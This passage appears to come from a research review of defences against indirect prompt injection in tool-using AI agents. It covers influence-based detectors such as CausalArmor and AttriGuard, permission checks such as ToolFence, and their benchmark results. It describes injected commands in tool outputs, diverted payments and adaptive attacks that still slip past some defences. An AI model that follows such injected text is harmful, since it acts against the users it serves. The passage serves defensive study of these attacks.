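Even an intended change can make the result worse. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Uncertainty to Action* using text steering, which inserts messages into an agent's context. Each message was an instruction to reflect on the goal, a critique of the agent's progress, a stronger model's next action, or a warning about common mistakes. They tried each kind of message after every step but the last in 1,864 recorded runs and let the agent finish, which produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

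On AppWorld, steering successful runs at a random step lowered the average score with all four kinds of message, by up to 0.14 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.32 for Qwen3.6-35B on a scale from 0 to 1. These runs already had the maximum score, so their scores could not rise. Some might also have failed if the agent had continued again from that step without a message, so the drop may not be entirely due to steering.

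The agent's uncertainty helped to identify failing runs, but messages often helped most at steps other than the most uncertain ones. Li and colleagues therefore trained a monitor on the measured changes in score and limited how many successful runs it could interrupt. Across 12 combinations of agent, benchmark and timing, the monitor raised scores by an average of 7.8 points compared with leaving the agent alone.

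## Tests on tool-using agents: influence and permission

Indirect prompt injection is a practical problem for any agent that reads emails, web pages or files. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026) traces it to the fact that language models receive the user's request and outside text in one context, both in ordinary language, and may treat any of it as a command. He et al. cite a reported flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an email extract sensitive data without the user clicking on anything.

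A successful injection makes an unwanted action more probable, so log-probability shifts might reveal an attack before the agent acts. CausalArmor and AttriGuard both use this idea. Their developers tested them mainly on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while some tool results contain injected instructions.

### The margin test in CausalArmor

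CausalArmor checks only privileged actions, such as sending a message, writing a file or running code. When the agent proposes one, a stand-in model supplies leave-one-out scores for the user's request and each tool result, divided by the number of tokens in the call. If $\bar{\Delta}_U$ is the score of the request and $\bar{\Delta}_S$ that of a tool result $S$, CausalArmor flags every $S$ for which

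$$\bar{\Delta}_S > \bar{\Delta}_U - \tau.$$

At the default setting, $\tau = 0$, CausalArmor flags any tool result that supports the call more than the request does. With a higher $\tau$, it flags more results. Suppose a planted command leads the scheduling assistant to make a 20-token booking call. Deleting the request lowers the call's log-probability by 0.41 nats, and deleting the note that contains the command lowers it by 2.89. Dividing by the call's length gives scores of 0.02 and 0.14 nats per token, so CausalArmor flags the note.

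Dividing by length makes no difference when $\tau$ is zero, the default, because both scores have the same divisor. It matters for other values, since a fixed margin in total nats would be stricter for some call lengths than for others. Kim and colleagues compare two scores instead of looking for calls that the request barely supports, because an agent that has simply misunderstood the user can also make such calls, even when no tool result stands out.

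When CausalArmor flags text, another language model removes the instructions from it and keeps the relevant facts. This model receives the user's request and the definition of the proposed tool, which help it identify the text that led to the call. CausalArmor then masks the agent's later reasoning and has the agent choose again. A false alarm therefore takes time and may remove some information, but it doesn't directly forbid the action.

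The table shows AgentDojo results as percentages. The attack figures are means over three kinds of attack, and the figures for ordinary tasks come from runs without attacks.

| Agent | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, CausalArmor | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, CausalArmor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.6 | 56.3 | 17.2 | 0.5 |
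| Claude 4 Sonnet | 89.4 | 82.5 | 8.2 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.8 | 86.6 | 6.5 | 0.1 |

CausalArmor stopped nearly all the attacks. Kim and colleagues describe ordinary performance as close to that of an undefended agent, but the task completion rate was 6 to 7 percentage points lower for the two stronger agents.

A comparison with PromptArmor, which cleans every tool result, is better evidence that the influence score is useful. PromptArmor and CausalArmor stopped about the same number of attacks, but agents using PromptArmor completed 8 to 15 points fewer ordinary tasks. They also took 1.8 to 2.4 times as long as undefended agents, compared with 1.2 to 1.3 times for agents using CausalArmor. The score evidently helped CausalArmor identify when cleaning was worth the delay and the risk of leaving tasks unfinished.

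DoomArena is a harder test, in which an attacking language model reads the conversation and changes the shop's product data in response. Kim and colleagues ran 115 retail tasks with Gemini 3 Pro, repeating them with five random seeds. CausalArmor reduced attack success from 88.9% to 3.7%, while success on ordinary tasks fell from 73.6% to 71.0%. PiGuard, a trained classifier, reduced attack success to 5.6% but lowered success on ordinary tasks to 55.1%. The attacker could delete information that the user's task required, so agents under attack could rarely finish that task with any defence, even one that kept attack success low.

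### Assumptions behind the probability bound

Kim and colleagues also derive a limit on the chance that an attack succeeds. Let $C'$ be the context after cleaning, $S'$ the cleaned text within it, and $Y^*$ the action the user wants. The proof makes two assumptions:

- With $S'$ removed, the log-probability of $Y^*$ exceeds that of every malicious action by at least $\beta > 0$ nats.
- Adding $S'$ back raises the log-probability of $Y^*$ by at least $\gamma > 0$ nats more than that of any malicious action.

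Together they imply that $Y^*$ leads every malicious action $Y$ by at least $\beta + \gamma$ nats in the cleaned context. Since the probability of $Y^*$ can't exceed 1, the probability of $Y$ is at most $e^{-(\beta + \gamma)}$. Adding up this limit over $m$ malicious actions and $T$ steps gives

$$\Pr(\text{attack succeeds}) \le T\, m\, e^{-(\beta + \gamma)}.$$

With 10 steps and 20 malicious actions, a combined lead of 5 nats gives a limit above 1, which guarantees nothing. A 1% limit requires a combined lead of 9.9 nats.

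Kim and colleagues' results support the assumptions indirectly. Agents usually complete ordinary tasks, which is consistent with the first assumption, and cleaning sharply lowers the influence scores of injected text, which is consistent with the second. Kim and colleagues don't measure $\beta$ or $\gamma$, and good average performance can't establish $\beta$ because it is the smallest lead over all steps and malicious actions.

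The second assumption also fails wherever the margin test flags nothing, because there is no cleaned text to remove or add back. Both shifts are then zero, and $\gamma$ can't be positive. The bound therefore applies only when detection and cleaning have worked, and it doesn't estimate how often they will. Kim and colleagues recommend combining CausalArmor with measures such as limited tool privileges and user confirmation for risky actions, rather than relying on it alone.

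### Information and control in AttriGuard

He et al. distinguish information from control. Outside text provides information when it supplies a fact the user's task needs, such as a price or an address. It exerts control when it makes the agent act in a way the task doesn't support. They designed AttriGuard to rewrite this text so as to weaken its control but keep its information, so that tool calls driven by control disappear in the replay.

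The main test used 882 attack cases from AgentDojo, four fixed kinds of attack, and four agent models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Without a defence, attack success rates exceeded 75% against GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B in the messaging and travel settings. With AttriGuard, no attack succeeded against any of the four models.

He and colleagues removed 62 of the original 944 attack cases and 4 of the 96 user tasks before testing. They excluded attacks that change only the agent's written answer, because AttriGuard checks only tool calls. They also excluded tasks in which the user lets outside text fully determine the action the attacker wants, for example by asking the agent to complete whatever is on a list that other people can edit. An agent that follows such a list is doing what the user asked, so there is no unwanted control to detect.

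The test still included cases of partial delegation. For example, if a user asks the agent to email Alice when a web page is in English and Bob when it isn't, the page's language may determine which of them gets the email, but nothing on the page can authorize the agent to add Carol.

With Llama, AttriGuard used about twice as many input tokens per task under attack as the undefended agent (45,419 compared with 22,770). With Gemini, it used only about 7% more, because the undefended agent used many of its tokens carrying out the attackers' instructions. AttriGuard increased average running time from 11 to 32 seconds for Gemini and from 14 to 41 seconds for Llama.

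CaMeL, a defence that plans the agent's work without letting it see outside data, also stopped every attack. But with Gemini, the agent completed only 38.0% of ordinary tasks under CaMeL, compared with 67.4% under AttriGuard and 57.6% with no defence. With Llama, AttriGuard lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks from 59.8% to 54.4%.

Stronger rewriting blocked more attacks, as expected. In a test with GPT-4.1 mini, 12.2% of attacks succeeded when AttriGuard only converted structured data to plain sentences, and none succeeded when it also turned direct address into reported statements. This supports the idea that attacks control the agent partly through command-like phrasing. The stronger setting also lowered success on ordinary tasks from 76.5% to 70.6%, so the rewriting or the replay evidently interfered with some legitimate calls.

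Fixed attacks can make a defence look stronger than it is, so He and colleagues also tested attacks that a program revised up to 200 times using feedback from the defence. With AttriGuard, 6.6% of these attacks succeeded against Gemini and 9.8% against Llama, on 61 cases. The other defences they tested this way let through between 25% and 82%. All the successful attacks against AttriGuard had a goal that could pass for a reasonable part of the user's task. A replay can't settle such cases, because whether the action belongs to the task depends on what the user permitted.

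### Permitted actions that look like attacks

In ordinary tests of a defence, the attacked and harmless runs differ in the outside text, the proposed action and whether that action is permitted. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, changed these three factors separately. They wrote 24 cases in which an agent sends money, sends an email, or adds someone to a calendar event or Slack workspace.

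In two versions of a money transfer, the user asks the agent to pay Alice. The user gives her account number in one version, and a banking tool supplies the same number in the other. The user has authorised the payment in both, and the agent makes the same call. Ahad and colleagues scored the call in each version with a reconstruction of CausalArmor's margin, which is the support for the call from the user's request minus the support from outside text. A lower margin makes the call look more like the result of an attack.

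Moving the value from the user to the tool lowered the margin in all 24 cases with both scoring models, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. The mean change was −1.18 with Llama (95% interval −1.28 to −1.08) and −1.01 with Gemma (−1.15 to −0.88). In every case, support from the request fell and support from the tool result rose. At CausalArmor's default threshold, the move changed the decision from "allow" to "flag" in 20 cases with Llama and 18 with Gemma, and never from "flag" to "allow".

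The score correctly measured the tool's influence, because the agent depended on the tool for the account number. But that dependence was part of doing what the user asked.

The scheduling assistant example shows why a shift can't be treated as a measure of permission. The table gives invented figures for the total shift, in nats, from changing one piece of the full context. In every row, the assistant books Friday with probability 0.90 in the full context.

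| Situation | Did the user permit the booking? | Request deleted | Note deleted | Note rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User asks for a booking on Friday | Yes | 2.89 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| User asks for the first day everyone is free, and the note gives Friday | Yes | 1.50 | 2.89 | 0.06 |
| Same request, but the note gives Tuesday and contains a command to book Friday | No | 0.41 | 2.89 | 3.11 |
| User prefers Friday but asks to confirm before any booking | No | 2.89 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

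The margin test would flag the second and third rows, although the user permitted the booking in the second. Rewriting the note instead of deleting it separates these two rows, because the rewrite keeps the fact about Friday. This is the advantage of AttriGuard's distinction between information and control.

Neither method helps with the last row, because an action can depend strongly on the user's words and still break the user's conditions. The shifts are the same as those in the first row because the request led the assistant to book, but in that same request the user told the assistant to wait.

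Ahad and colleagues also found evidence in the measure's favour, which shows that the margin contains information about attacks. They compared each authorised call that relied on a tool with an unauthorised call to the same function, such as a payment to Mallory instead of Alice. The unauthorised calls' margins were lower by an average of 0.53 with Llama and 0.46 with Gemma. The unauthorised call had the lower margin in 17 of the 24 cases with Llama and 23 with Gemma.

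However, the harmless change of source moved the margin farther on average than the loss of authorisation did. It moved the margin farther in 23 of the 24 cases with Llama, but in only 14 with Gemma. No threshold separated the two kinds of action cleanly. Each figure below is out of 48 scored actions derived from the 24 cases.

| Threshold | Scorer | Authorised actions flagged | Unauthorised actions flagged |
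|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Llama | 30 | 36 |
| Default | Gemma | 35 | 44 |
| Set so that no authorised action is flagged | Llama | 0 | 12 |
| Set so that no authorised action is flagged | Gemma | 0 | 18 |

Ahad and colleagues used only a few cases, which they constructed so that a value's source could change. These cases don't show how often legitimate calls look like attacks in practice. The researchers also supplied the unauthorised calls for the models to score, so these figures don't describe calls that agents chose to make.

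A smaller set of ordinary benchmark tasks, with 29 privileged decisions, shows the same pattern. The request was the main source of support in 75.0% of decisions when the user had supplied the necessary value, but in only 16.7% when the agent had to look it up.

CausalArmor's code was unavailable, so Ahad and colleagues rebuilt its score from the published description. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, their version completed 51.5% of ordinary tasks and let 3.4% of attacks through. Kim and colleagues reported 56.3% and at most 0.6% for the original with the same agent. The reconstruction is close enough to test the published formula, but its error rates may differ from the original's.

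CausalArmor's score often flags legitimate calls, but the defence still performs well on AgentDojo, probably in part because of how it responds to a flag. The reconstructed defence was triggered in 18 of 26 harmless decisions. Cleaning then added an average of 2.4 seconds, but the agent could still make the permitted call afterwards. The same score would cause far more harm in a system that blocked every flagged call.

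Ahad and colleagues also tested AttriGuard. It allowed every run in which the outside text was harmless, as expected from the distinction between information and control. It did worse when the context included a directive that conflicted with the user's request, blocking 113 of 240 authorised calls (47.1%) and 87 of 240 unauthorised ones (36.3%). The 95% interval for the difference runs from a block rate 36.3 points lower for unauthorised calls to one 14.6 points higher, so these data don't show that AttriGuard treated either group more strictly.

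AttriGuard did better when Ahad and colleagues let agents run to the end. Over 14 tasks with conflicting text, the unauthorised result occurred in 17 of 70 runs without the defence and 2 of 70 with it. The authorised result occurred in 38 runs without it and 47 with it, though the interval for this difference includes zero. After AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised call, the agent usually recovered and did what the user wanted (12 of 13 times). It never did so after AttriGuard blocked an authorised call (0 of 9), so the harm from a false alarm depends heavily on what the agent can do next.

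### Changing only the stated source

The tests above measure whether a defence can recognise permission. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents themselves give less weight to sources that have no authority over a decision. It used 450 constructed tasks, each with one correct next action.

They judged authority separately for the choice of tool and for each argument. For example, an old address in an agent's memory is irrelevant to whether to send an email, but it could be used in place of the correct recipient. Each task therefore had three decisions to test.

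For each decision, the researchers added a statement to the context and marked it as coming from either a trusted current source or an untrusted external one, keeping its wording and position the same. Some statements supported the correct choice and others named a competing one. Across five open-weight models, changing the marker changed the agent's choice in 5.4% of cases when the statement named a competing choice and 1.7% when it supported the correct one. The rate for statements naming a competing choice ranged from 0.8% for Qwen3-4B to 15.0% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

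Most of these changes were improvements. With competing statements, switching the marker from trusted to untrusted changed 4.0% of all choices from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. The models evidently discounted untrusted text, but not completely. In a test that scored the correct choice by summing the log-odds of its tokens, a competing statement lowered the score by 2.08 when marked as trusted and by 1.10 when marked as untrusted.

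The effect on errors was modest. The models chose wrongly in 6.7% of cases before any statement was added, and in 9.5% when an untrusted competing statement was added and the prompt had an explicit policy on which sources the model may rely on. Without the policy, the error rate with the untrusted statement was 14.9%. The policy cut Mistral's error rate from 20.8% to 2.7%, but DeepSeek's rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. Telling an agent which sources have authority can help a lot, but it doesn't ensure that the agent will comply.

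A correct action can also hide dependence on a source that shouldn't count. In one task, the user authorised two bags for a flight, but an out-of-date preference was for four. Qwen3-4B chose two. When Liao and colleagues deleted the current authorisation, it chose four, and when they deleted the old preference as well, it chose two again. In 2.4% of comparisons, deleting the authorised evidence made the choice wrong and then deleting the unauthorised evidence corrected it. The old preference had no visible effect while the current authorisation was present, much as a redundant document has no leave-one-out effect while its duplicate is present.

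These rates describe tasks designed to contain conflicting evidence. A text label is also only a rough substitute for knowing where information came from, and permission can be hard to label. In the study, three outside annotators reviewed 300 of the decisions, and their consensus matched the researchers' labels for 78.9% of the individual pieces of evidence.

### Adding a permission check

A system that decides whether a tool call may run needs a statement of what the user permitted that doesn't depend on the suspect text. In *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a language model writes this statement from the user's request and trusted tool descriptions before the agent reads anything else. The statement lists the permitted tools and effects, where each argument may come from, and limits such as a spending cap. A fixed program then checks every call against it.

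Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill. A diverted payment would use the same tool as the correct one and might have the same amount, but its recipient would not come from the bill. The system must therefore record the source of each argument. It also needs to know what each source may be used for, because permission to take the recipient from the bill doesn't imply permission to raise the amount based on it. *PACE* (2026) therefore records where values came from separately from the permission, which limits a call's purpose, resources, arguments and budget.

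These rules also have to be specific to each tool. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) points out that an argument called "query" may be harmless search text in one tool and a command that changes a database in another. If an argument matters for permission and its origin is unclear, the paper's method treats the value as untrusted.

A list written in advance can leave out steps the task turns out to need. ToolFence sends such cases to a separate language model, which can extend the permission if the step serves the request. On AgentDojo with Qwen3-Max, this combination reduced attack success from 21.2% to 0% and ordinary task success by 2.0 points. The language models that write and extend the permissions can still misread a vague request, in which case the check may enforce the wrong permissions. A permitted source can also contain false information.

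Influence can still help decide which tool calls need review. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) distinguishes outside text that fills in a detail of a permitted action from text that extends what the agent may do. If a user asks the agent to find a report and send it to Alice, a search result may supply the file's identifier but can't add another recipient. The proposed system, SARA, records when outside text suggests an action. That record can prompt a review but doesn't determine whether the call is allowed. In a full review, the user's goal, the authorised steps so far and the source of each argument must all support the call. In the four main tests, at most 0.63% of attacks succeeded.
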